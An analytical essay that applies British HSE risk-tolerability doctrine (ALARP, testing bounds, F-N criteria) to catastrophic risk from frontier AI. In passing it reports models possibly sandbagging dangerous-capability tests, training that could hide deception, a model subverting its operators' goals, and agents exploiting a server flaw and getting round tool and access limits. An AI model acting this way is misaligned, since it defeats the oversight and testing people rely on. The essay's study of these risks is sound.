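In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor compares safety engineering with frontier AI development. Safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of the process they are assessing, while frontier AI developers have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. The engineer concludes that traditional methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI. The article is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers warn that such AI could cause human extinction, but it gives only its author's views.

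People can count the failures of some parts of an AI system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Public databases also collect reports of AI incidents, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that reporting is voluntary and that the databases do not work together. Even a complete record might cover the wrong kinds of accident. In R2P2, HSE warns that a small sample of accidents can mislead, while a broad one may include accidents that developed differently from the one in question. Thousands of reports of chatbots giving bad medical advice would be a poor guide to how often a model might escape human control.

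Without accident data, people turn to expert opinion. The engineer writing for MIRI cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The engineer considers the likelihood "extremely high" but acknowledges that others' estimates vary widely. The survey figure covers AI as a whole, while HSE's limits apply to the yearly risk from a particular hazard.

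Disagreement this large can make the tolerability triangle useless. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% over the next century, and another thinks it is ten thousand times less likely. Spread evenly over the century, the first estimate is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for members of the public. The second is about 1 in 10 million a year, well inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE can work with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten, but these experts would disagree about whether to ban the activity or leave it alone. More surveys are unlikely to settle this because, as the engineer observes, the case for expecting extinction depends largely on arguments about how intelligent minds behave, and people differ in how convincing they find them.

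### How much testing can show

Developers can test a model before release, but the number of tests limits how far the results can stand in for an accident record. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than this, the tester would very probably have seen a failure.

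If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, that supports a claim that it fails no more than once in 100 trials. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, and 1 in a million takes 3 million. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester who sees one would need roughly 47,000 trials to support the 1 in 10,000 claim.

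Testers can run software through 30,000 trials fairly easily. But HSE's limits are yearly, and a popular model might answer a billion requests in a year. To keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, the chance per request would have to be below 1 in 10 trillion. To show that, testers would need 30 trillion trials without a failure, or 30,000 years of use at that rate.

A nuclear plant could not pass a test like this either. To support the figure of 1 in 10 million in HSE's pump example directly, engineers would need 30 million reactor-years without the accident. Instead, they estimate the chances of pump failure and shutdown failure separately and multiply them. About 300 years of pump operation and 300,000 successful shutdowns, collected from many plants, would give comparable support to those two estimates. An AI developer could try the same approach with separate safeguards,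 but would have to show that whatever defeats one does not also defeat the others.

HSE's experience with computers suggests that it would be difficult to judge a risk tolerable without an accident record. In 1992, HSE held that the lowest failure rate anyone could justifiably claim for safety-critical reactor software was about one failure in every 10,000 times the reactor needed it. Complex programs can contain design faults that are hard to find, and they have too many possible combinations of inputs to test. HSE insisted on backing up the computer with a simpler, hard-wired shutdown system. It was wary of using a second program as the backup because experiments had shown that designers working separately on the same problem sometimes make similar mistakes. A developer who uses one AI model to check another may have the same problem, particularly if the two models were trained on similar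 data.

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, points out that people may give a released model very different inputs from those the testers tried. Kasirzadeh's main concern is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The results depend on the testers' skill and imagination, which real attackers may exceed. An attacker searches for a request that works rather than choosing requests at random from ordinary use, so 30,000 failed attempts by testers are weaker evidence of safety than 30,000 random trials without a failure would be.

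A model may also behave differently during a test. Collman, Rogero and Brewer warn in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, another article in MIRI's series, that highly capable models will probably be able to underperform on purpose when developers test them for dangerous abilities. The engineer writing for MIRI connects this with the standard distinction in reliability work between evident and hidden failures. A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure because the driver notices it straight away, while a flat spare is a hidden failure because the driver may discover it only in an emergency. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to deceive better, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one and lower the failure count without reducing the danger.

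Testing is still useful. A failed test is strong evidence of a problem, and a tester who already has good reasons to expect a low failure rate needs fewer successful trials to be confident. But those reasons have to come from outside the tests, for example from an understanding of how the model works.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* summarises an attempt by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) to adapt techniques from nuclear and aerospace safety to AI. They work forward from a model's capabilities to possible harms and backward from harms to their causes, much as engineers do with event trees and fault trees. They also try to represent how a harm might grow as it accumulates, as adversaries exploit it, or as it spreads through society.

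The most detailed numerical work comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It applies the general method described in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

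For each kind of attack, they estimated how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. Multiplying the four gives an expected yearly loss in dollars. To estimate the chance of success, they broke the attack into steps, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it, and asked how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had.

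The researchers first made these estimates for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents and expert review. Then they asked how the estimates would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task on one of two cybersecurity benchmarks. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts made separate estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, then discussed their reasons and revised their figures. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also got estimates from a language model playing five experts. Finally, they used a computer to draw thousands of values from the ranges each expert considered plausible and combine them into a distribution of total risk.

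The best AI of October 2025 increased the modelled expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The modelled risk was much higher for an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but this may reflect the language model's estimates more than the effect of AI. The language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and it gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average.

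The human experts' and the language model's estimates of the probability of each step differed by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers differed much more. For the small-business scenario, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. A few very high values pulled the experts' average above the middle half of their own distribution. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline.

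Murray and colleagues say that nobody should use their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when one person calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate". They have probably succeeded. Their results show, for example, that experts differ less about whether an attack would succeed than about how many attacks there would be.

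But cybercrime is a favourable case because it already has a record. The researchers preferred scenarios that had often happened before, and they measured harm in money. Even so, they found the data poor, because attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. If nine experts can disagree by this much about ransomware, an estimate for human extinction, which has no baseline, would be far less certain.

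Breaking an extinction scenario into steps could also make it look safer than it is. Suppose the scenario has six steps and an expert gives each a 10% chance. If the steps are independent, the total is one in a million. If one underlying fact, such as a model secretly working against its developer, would make all six steps likely, the total could be close to 10%. Murray and colleagues partly guard against this by asking experts to assume at each step that the previous one has succeeded, but that helps only if the experts can imagine what else would then be true. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly warns that numerical scores in general can hide uncertainty behind false precision. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as numerical ones.

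### What the sceptics want

The MIRI writers are sceptical about developers' safety claims, but they want developers to publish numbers. Collman and colleagues reviewed safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had issued between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the five stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions, or explained how it would estimate that risk. Collman and colleagues think a company should put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and update it as understanding improves. A company that is very uncertain could honestly give a wide range. If it thinks the risk is low enough to continue, others could then examine and challenge its figure.

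Collman and colleagues are more worried about dangers that the frameworks leave out. The frameworks identify particular threats and set tests for them, but do not estimate the total risk, including from threats the company has missed. Their example is Anthropic's decision to leave highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because researchers did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is no reason to treat a risk as small. They say that companies in mature industries assume they have probably overlooked something important and allow for it.

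Kasirzadeh treats this as a measurement problem. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a developer infers it from evidence such as test results. The inference may be invalid if that evidence does not track the risk. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, which Kasirzadeh examined most closely, assessed one model at a time, although several models that each passed could cause a catastrophe together. Until better methods exist, Kasirzadeh suggests that the burden of proof should fall on the developer at the higher levels of risk. That would mean stricter thresholds, longer and more varied testing, and release in small stages.

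These objections considerably weaken any claim that a frontier model's yearly risk falls below a particular number. But Kasirzadeh's remedy is close to what HSE already does when it cannot estimate a probability.

### Judging a risk when nobody knows the odds

HSE's R2P2 distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Assessors face uncertainty when they know which factors matter but cannot say precisely how likely or severe the harm would be. They are ignorant when they are unaware of a factor.

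Uncertainty can arise because the data are sparse, as in the cyberattack estimates, or because nobody knows whether the assessor's model of the process is right. HSE says the hardest cases are those in which nobody can test the competing models. Confidence then depends on how the assessor chooses the experts and guards against bias. Predictions of what a much more capable AI would do are largely of this kind.

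HSE responds to ignorance by consulting many disciplines and communities, and by publishing its thinking early enough for others to spot what it has missed. Collman and colleagues would presumably approve, though the remedy is modest. Consultation makes an oversight less likely, but nobody can show that it has found everything.

HSE has a more definite procedure for dealing with uncertainty, set out in a diagram in R2P2's first appendix. One axis shows growing uncertainty about how likely an event is, and the other about its consequences. Where both are fairly well known, assessors use conventional risk assessment. As the likelihood becomes less certain, they put more emphasis on the consequences, and when it is highly uncertain they assume that the event will happen. When the consequences are highly uncertain, assessors choose some to attribute to the hazard and plan for those.

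HSE gives the example of a chemical that might cause cancer. If assessors assume that exposure will cause cancer, very strict controls apply immediately. They can choose a scenario anywhere between the most likely worst case and the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain they are.

Applied to AI, this approach would let the two experts who disagreed by a factor of ten thousand stop debating the probability that a model escapes human control. They would assume that it does, then ask what the model could do and whether the safeguards would stop it. Evidence about a model's abilities would then matter more than evidence about how often it misbehaves. If a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, even an attacker who broke through all its safeguards would gain little. Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds has a similar logic.

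The approach still depends on tests that can miss some of what a model can do. Collman and colleagues point out that a test shows the least a model can do, because someone may later find a way to get more out of it. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, but it accepts that a persistent lack of evidence after a thorough search may be informative. For a model that might be hiding its abilities, the search would have to include ways of detecting that.

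HSE's practice shows that regulators can reject a technology without estimating how often accidents would occur. HSE says that its nuclear inspectors would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions a loss of liquid coolant speeds up the nuclear reaction. The extra heat then turns more coolant to steam, and the reaction can run away. Because the inspectors object to the design itself, an operator could not persuade them by calculating that these conditions seldom occur.

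### Does every extinction scenario make a system intolerable?

Requiring assessors to assume that the worst will happen would prohibit almost everything, including systems that might prevent other catastrophes. HSE treats some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are, and human extinction is presumably among them. If assessors must also assume that an uncertain event will occur, anyone who can imagine a way for a piece of software, even a chess program, to cause extinction could have it banned.

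HSE avoids this by invoking the precautionary principle only when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur. It accepts either a resemblance to activities already known to be dangerous or a sound theoretical explanation of how the activity could cause harm, tested by peer review where necessary, and the chess program has neither.

In 1992, HSE similarly thought it unreasonable to require proof that a nuclear plant could survive every imaginable natural event, such as a large meteorite strike. It asked instead for extra strength in all the major components, so that the plant would probably withstand more than the estimates required. The engineer writing for MIRI likewise treats a reactor explosion at an oil refinery as a credible scenario, but not a meteorite strike.

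It is harder to say whether extinction caused by a frontier model meets the condition. For misuse, the evidence is fairly good. Murray and colleagues cite cases from 2025 in which AI gave attackers meaningful help, and a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would resemble hazards that governments already control. For loss of control, the argument relies more on theory, with some experimental support. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic has demonstrated one of its models trying to subvert its operators' goals. This is evidence for one step in the causal account, but it does not show that a model could carry out the remaining steps against human resistance.

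The engineer writing for MIRI uses an example from the Manhattan Project to show how the condition can work when the science is good. Some of the physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They had a plausible mechanism, so the fear deserved investigation. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. The physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the answer, and the work went ahead. AI researchers also have plausible mechanisms for catastrophe, but they have no comparable theory that could rule them out.

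Critics could object that HSE's test still depends on probability, since deciding whether a causal account is plausible means roughly judging how probable it is. That is true, and HSE does not say how plausible an account has to be. But people can more easily agree that a danger deserves to be taken seriously than agree whether its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. For example, the experts in the survey who answered 5% and those who answered 10% could all agree that the danger deserves to be taken seriously.

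Even when there is good reason for concern, HSE does not automatically impose a ban. People may continue to use the suspected carcinogen under strict controls. HSE considers a ban when assessors can find no control measure that they "could feel confident would work in practice", or when nothing will settle society's concerns about the risk. It says such cases are rare because modern technology can control most risks.

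Frontier AI might be one of the exceptions. Collman and colleagues say that protections against misuse tend to collapse within days or even minutes of a model's public release. The engineer writing for MIRI doubts that anyone could contain a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and concludes that nobody should build one until the science is much better. If these writers are right about the safeguards, such a system would fall in HSE's unacceptable region without anyone having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A developer who disagreed would have to show either that its model could not cause the harm or that its controls would hold if the model tried.

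## What happens to the doctrine when the hazard keeps changing?

To show that its controls would hold, a developer has to describe the model, its users and what it can reach. The operator of a reactor or a chemical works has to give a similar description of its plant, but can expect it to stay roughly true for years. A description of a frontier model may be out of date within months, because users connect the model to new tools and the developer replaces it. Critics can therefore argue that no judgement about whether the risk is tolerable will last long enough to be useful.

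### What an industrial assessor can hold fixed

HSE estimates risk for a hypothetical person who is in "some fixed relation to the hazard". For a chemical that causes harm over years, this might be someone in good health who works exactly forty hours a week. Nuclear assessors define several such people, including a child who is always in the house nearest the site and someone who stays at the most dangerous spot throughout a release of radioactivity. These descriptions remain useful because the plant stays where it is and keeps doing the same job.

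ONR can assess a new reactor design for general use in Britain before it has a site. Its acceptance covers only sites within a stated range of conditions, and it assesses the actual site later. It also expects designers to explain how the reactor evolved from earlier designs, and why they kept some features and rejected others.

HSE tells assessors who use accident records to question whether the relationship between accidents and time has stayed constant, because technology and public expectations change. For frontier AI, there may be no suitable period for such a record, because one long enough to contain many serious incidents would mostly cover models far less capable than today's.

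### A model without a fixed boundary

Risk management standards normally start by defining a system's purpose and boundaries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains why both are hard to define for a general-purpose model. What the model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Other companies may fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) and build it into products in different industries. There is no standard way to list everything such a product depends on or to assign responsibility where its parts connect. A bank and a hospital could build two different systems from the same model that its developer never assessed.

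British regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. When the railways were split into separate companies for track and trains, HSE found it harder to tell who could control a risk. But there were few companies, and each knew who the others were, whereas the developer of a popular AI model may not know who has modified it.

Tools can create a hazard even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models working on real websites exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form when they should not have. Claude also sometimes worked around a restriction to reach data, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. One form went to a local police department, and *Anthropic says Claude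 AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the older model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information about a homicide.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little harm and were much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. The cases are weak evidence about catastrophe, but good evidence that an assessor has to examine a model together with its access. A model with no internet connection can invent a police tip but cannot send it. Anthropic was running these models itself, so it could investigate what they had done and then, as IANS reported, restrict some kinds of internet access during testing. It would have much less control over a model running on somebody else's computers.

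### Successors and open copies

Developers also replace their models quickly, whereas nuclear operators expect a reactor to run for decades. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four of them come from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu released the first in July 2025 and the others at intervals of seven, four and two months.

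Open-weight models also follow closely behind closed ones, which people can use only through a service that the developer controls. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

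Three months is at the low end of the estimates. The research group Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. Public scores may therefore understate the gap. But even the longest of these estimates is under a year.

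### When only one developer adopts a safeguard

The lag can sharply reduce what a safeguard against misuse achieves. Suppose a developer is about to release a closed model that could help criminals with cyberattacks. A filter would cost £1 million to build and prevent £2 million of harm a year. The developer expects to offer the model for three years, so the filter would prevent £6 million of harm if criminals couldn't get similar help elsewhere.

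Suppose that an equally capable open model with no filter appears after 93 days, and that every criminal switches to it. The filter then prevents only about £510,000 of harm, roughly half its cost. If the open model takes six and a half months to arrive, the filter prevents about £1.08 million of harm and just covers its cost. The filter would fail a plain cost-benefit test in the first case and pass it in the second. Under a gross disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to build it in both cases.

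The example probably understates the filter's value. Some criminals would not switch, and the open model might have its own safeguards, although people who can modify a model can often remove them. The developer could also use the filter on its next model, which would again be ahead of the open ones. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the gap "resets every release cycle". A leading developer that keeps its filter can therefore keep delaying misuse of the newest abilities, which gives defenders a few months to prepare.

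The lag matters much less for accidents in a developer's own systems. If Anthropic had restricted its models' internet access earlier, no open model would have submitted those forms instead.

A developer also probably couldn't use the lag as a reason to refuse a safeguard. ALARP covers only the risks that a duty holder controls, so HSE leaves it to the government to consider whether higher rail fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. An AI developer would likewise have to control the risk from its own model and leave the effect of rival models to others.

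A regulator can consider risks beyond a single operator's. ONR first decides whether an operator has reduced its own risk to ALARP. If the operator has not, ONR then considers whether stopping work at one site would increase the risk at another. ONR can do this because it regulates all the nuclear sites in Great Britain. A British AI regulator would have no such power over a foreign developer that puts a model online for anyone to download. HSE recognised in 2001 that for some new risks, such as those from releasing genetically modified organisms, only international action would have any effect.

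Banning an open model after its release would not remove the existing copies. HSE has dealt with hazards that were already widespread, and gives asbestos as an example. The asbestos ban did not remove it from existing buildings, so somebody has to take it out before demolition. But nobody can collect every copy of a model. The remedy would have to protect potential targets instead, for instance by repairing the software that attackers are likely to target.

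### ALARP without settled good practice

When HSE accepts good practice in place of a fresh ALARP calculation, it assumes that the practice was the right balance between cost and risk when it was adopted and is still up to date.

Neither assumption is safe for frontier AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and deal with systems built for a narrow task. Researchers have no stable consensus on what should replace them, and some new safety practices may undermine established ones. Many developers judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline. They choose different baselines, including their own previous model, so a developer who asks "What more can I do?" has no agreed starting point.

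The doctrine's defenders can reply that good practice has always changed. ONR expects it to change as technology improves, costs fall and people learn from accidents. The operator of an old plant must compare the plant with the standards for a new one, and close any gap unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. Under a similar rule, a developer still offering last year's model would have to consider giving it this year's safeguards. That duty would be useful, since Anthropic's October report included an older model.

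British regulators also have rules for hazards with no good practice of their own. HSE looks for practice in comparable circumstances that it could transfer or adapt. If a new hazard resembles an existing one, HSE compares the risks and requires strict controls. ONR normally gives little further attention to an activity whose risk is broadly acceptable, unless the activity is new or complex.

Biology offers a closer precedent than nuclear power. Britain's 2000 regulations on the contained use of genetically modified organisms list 14 general principles of safe work and, as HSE describes them, also require people to apply accepted good practice "in step with evolving scientific knowledge and technological developments". The legal duty can stay the same while the measures that satisfy it change. For AI, a similar duty might require developers to reassess a model whenever they give it a new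 kind of access, without specifying which test to use.

HSE also thinks approved codes of practice suit rapidly developing technology. A company may depart from a code if it complies with the law in another way, but if HSE prosecutes, the company has to show that it did comply. This would let AI developers try better safeguards without waiting for a new code.

These rules make the lack of settled practice less damaging, but they don't provide evidence that a safeguard works. HSE accepts that a measure's full effect may take time to appear, and that in the meantime it may check only whether companies have adopted the measure. With AI, the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. A regulator could then know that every company had installed a filter without knowing whether the filter had prevented any harm.

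### Can reviews keep pace?

HSE does not set a single review interval for every industry. Nuclear operators must carry out periodic safety reviews, in which they examine the plant's history, its ageing and any advances in safety standards. ONR says these reviews should look at least ten years ahead. ONR published its own account of the doctrine in 2017, revised it in 2024 and plans to review it again in 2027.

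AI developers already work to a much shorter cycle. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a document on each new model. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle, measured by the time a person would need, doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/5.5) over an interval of *t* months.

| Interval | Example | Growth in task length |
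|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic's risk reports, at their most frequent | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | Anthropic's risk reports, at their least frequent | 2.1 times |
| 3 years | ONR's next review of its own document | About 90 times |
| 10 years | Minimum period a nuclear safety review looks ahead | About 3.7 million times |

Nobody should expect the trend to continue for ten years, and danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do. But the table suggests that reviewing AI on a nuclear timetable would be useless, while a review every few months might be adequate.

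The comparison is a little unfair to nuclear regulators, who check sites more often than every ten years. ONR inspects sites throughout their lives, and new projects need its permission at key stages of construction and commissioning. This is the more useful part of the system to copy for a fast-moving technology. A developer would have to reassess the risk before releasing a new model, connecting it to a new kind of tool or offering it to many more people, however recent the last review was.

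Anthropic's recent practice suggests that frequent reassessment is possible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) examined whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic might later add to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. A year later, that policy included regular risk reports.

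Fast reporting has drawbacks, though. The pilot report covered the models in use in the summer of 2025 and was already slightly out of date when it appeared, but it had two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its new model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and corrected it three days later. One correction made clear that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system, an important difference for anyone relying on the monitoring as a safeguard. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the report quickly, but an outside reviewer would need enough time to find such errors before release.

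Whether reviewers have enough time depends on whether the developer has to wait for them. If a proper review takes three months and a developer releases a model every two months, the reviewers will fall further behind with each release. In the nuclear industry, the operator has to wait, because ONR can withhold permission until it is satisfied. AI developers who review themselves under voluntary commitments can set both the release date and the time allowed for the review. A regulator with ONR's powers could delay a release until the review was finished, so that the hazard changed no faster than people could assess it.

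This works only while somebody can still withdraw the model or change its safeguards. A developer can do both with a closed model, but not with the copies of an open one. The review before an open release would therefore have to look well ahead, as a nuclear safety review does, and cover what people might add to the model in later years and whether they could remove its safeguards. A developer that cannot answer those questions could keep the model closed until it can.

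## Do limits on risk per person work when everyone is exposed at once?

HSE's best-known limits apply to the risk each person faces. For a member of the public, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. That is sensible for people who live near a chemical works, but if a frontier model could kill everyone at once, the same limit would allow about a 1% chance of human extinction over a century.

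### What individual risk leaves out

To calculate individual risk near a plant, assessors combine the chance of each important kind of failure with the dose that would reach a hypothetical person at a particular spot. HSE explained in 1992 that the result depends on the weather and on whether the person is indoors. At a coastal site, for example, the wind may blow the release out to sea. Assessors then add up the chances of death from every kind of failure to get a yearly risk of death for someone who lives, say, within half a mile.

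Individual risk doesn't depend on how many people are exposed, so a plant beside one farmhouse and an identical plant beside a town could have the same individual risk. HSE accepted that individual risk is "not an adequate measure of the total risks", because the number of people at risk also matters. It gave the example of a supermarket near a hazardous site. Each shopper is there so briefly that the individual risk is very small, but the shop is full of people, so a major accident would be a disaster. When HSE advises on planning applications, it therefore treats a shop with 100 people in it at peak times like a development of ten houses.

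The gap is much wider for a global hazard. Suppose that each of the world's 8 billion people has a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying because of AI each year, perhaps through bad medical advice or faulty machinery. About 800,000 people would die every year, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than a few thousand. Now suppose instead that AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone at once. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths per year are the same as before, but in nearly every year nobody would die.

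Over a century, scattered deaths at this rate would total about 80 million, but humanity would survive. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would amount to about a 1% chance of extinction over the same century (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰). Under HSE's individual limit, both risks are at the upper edge of the tolerable region. An extinction risk of 1 in a million a year would reach the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, although its expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

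The two cases also differ for someone who cares only about their own family. If the risks are independent, the chance that a parent and two children all die of this cause in the same year is 1 in a trillion. If the cause would kill everyone at once, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

One problem is that the limit on individual risk is there for fairness. It stops a company from putting a few neighbours in serious danger for the benefit of everyone else. When everyone faces the same danger, there is no such minority to protect, and the limit doesn't show whether the total risk is too large. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to Chauncey Starr, who found that the two often conflict. The paper also argues that society has not accepted any risk tolerance for AI, individual or societal.

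### Canvey Island and the F-N curve

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. Analysts usually show this kind of risk on an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. A regulator can draw a line on the graph and object to any plant whose curve goes above it.

In R2P2, HSE limits the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people to 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a judgement about Canvey Island, a community beside a group of industrial installations on the Thames. HSE surveyed the chance of a major accident there, and calculated that the safety improvements that followed had cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed HSE's reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

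The criterion's frequency has stayed the same over the years, but the number of deaths has fallen from 500 to 50. HSE gave the figure of 500 in 1992, when it described the criterion as an advisory committee had used it for the transport of dangerous substances. The later figure is considerably stricter, and HSE's explanation of the criterion in R2P2 doesn't mention the change, so even the starting point is uncertain by a factor of ten. The criterion is also a political judgement about one existing site, where the alternative was to close or rebuild local industry. HSE thought that society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it had some choice about accepting the hazard, and society has some choice about new AI models.

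### Extending the criterion to 8 billion deaths

Applying the criterion to a larger accident requires a slope, which determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise. The advisory committee used a slope of −1, so an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times rarer. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that every single event on such a line carries the same risk, measured as frequency multiplied by deaths. For HSE's criterion, that product is 50/5,000, or one expected death per century.

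Some regulators want a steeper line because they regard one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total toll. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch limit for nuclear accidents has a slope of −2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer.

If *a* is 1 for a slope of −1 and 2 for a slope of −2, the highest tolerable frequency is

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^*a*

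For 8 billion deaths, a slope of −1 gives a limit of 1.25 in a trillion a year, and a slope of −2 gives about 8 in 10²¹. HSE's individual limit for the public is 80 million times looser than the first and about 10¹⁶ times looser than the second.

Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also used astronomical evidence to set an upper bound on the risk. One group put the risk below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life and called this bound "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Kent multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised the collider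 if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone wasn't reassuring, although the true risk might well be zero.

Kent then looked at British policy on radioactive waste, which in effect accepted no more than a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing about five people. Scaling that limit up to the whole population implies a limit well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

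Kent also discusses a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. This standard most resembles HSE's method for setting individual limits, which also started from risks that people already ran.

| Basis for the limit | Highest yearly chance of everyone dying |
|---|---|
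| HSE's individual limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, slope of −1 | 1.25 in a trillion |
| Kent's scaling of British radiation policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, slope of −2 | 8 in 10²¹ |

The lower rows are not HSE policy. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium, so it can hardly settle how much risk of extinction is tolerable. The calculation also extends a judgement about 50 deaths to an event 160 million times larger.

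Still, the limit in every other row is at least 100,000 times stricter than the individual limit. Treating 1 in 10,000 as the tolerability limit for catastrophic AI risk means using the only figure in the table that does not depend on how many people die.

No amount of testing could show that a model meets the stricter limits. Kent considers the objection that such limits are utopian and would stop many worthwhile activities, and replies that nobody has shown this and that more research before the collider started could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk a great deal. That is a fair answer for a collider, but AI researchers have no theory comparable to physics to draw on. A limit of about 1 in a trillion would in effect require them to show that a model cannot cause extinction, rather than that it probably won't. HSE's refusal to accept some extreme consequences at any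 probability leads to much the same requirement.

### Objections to criterion lines

Specialists have also criticised criterion lines for ordinary industrial accidents. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that the lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the Northside plant can have only one kind of serious accident, while the Southside plant can have three:

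| Deaths in the accident | Northside, yearly chance | Southside, yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 in a million | 180 in a million |
| 500 | None | 18 in a million |
| 5,000 | None | 2 in a million |

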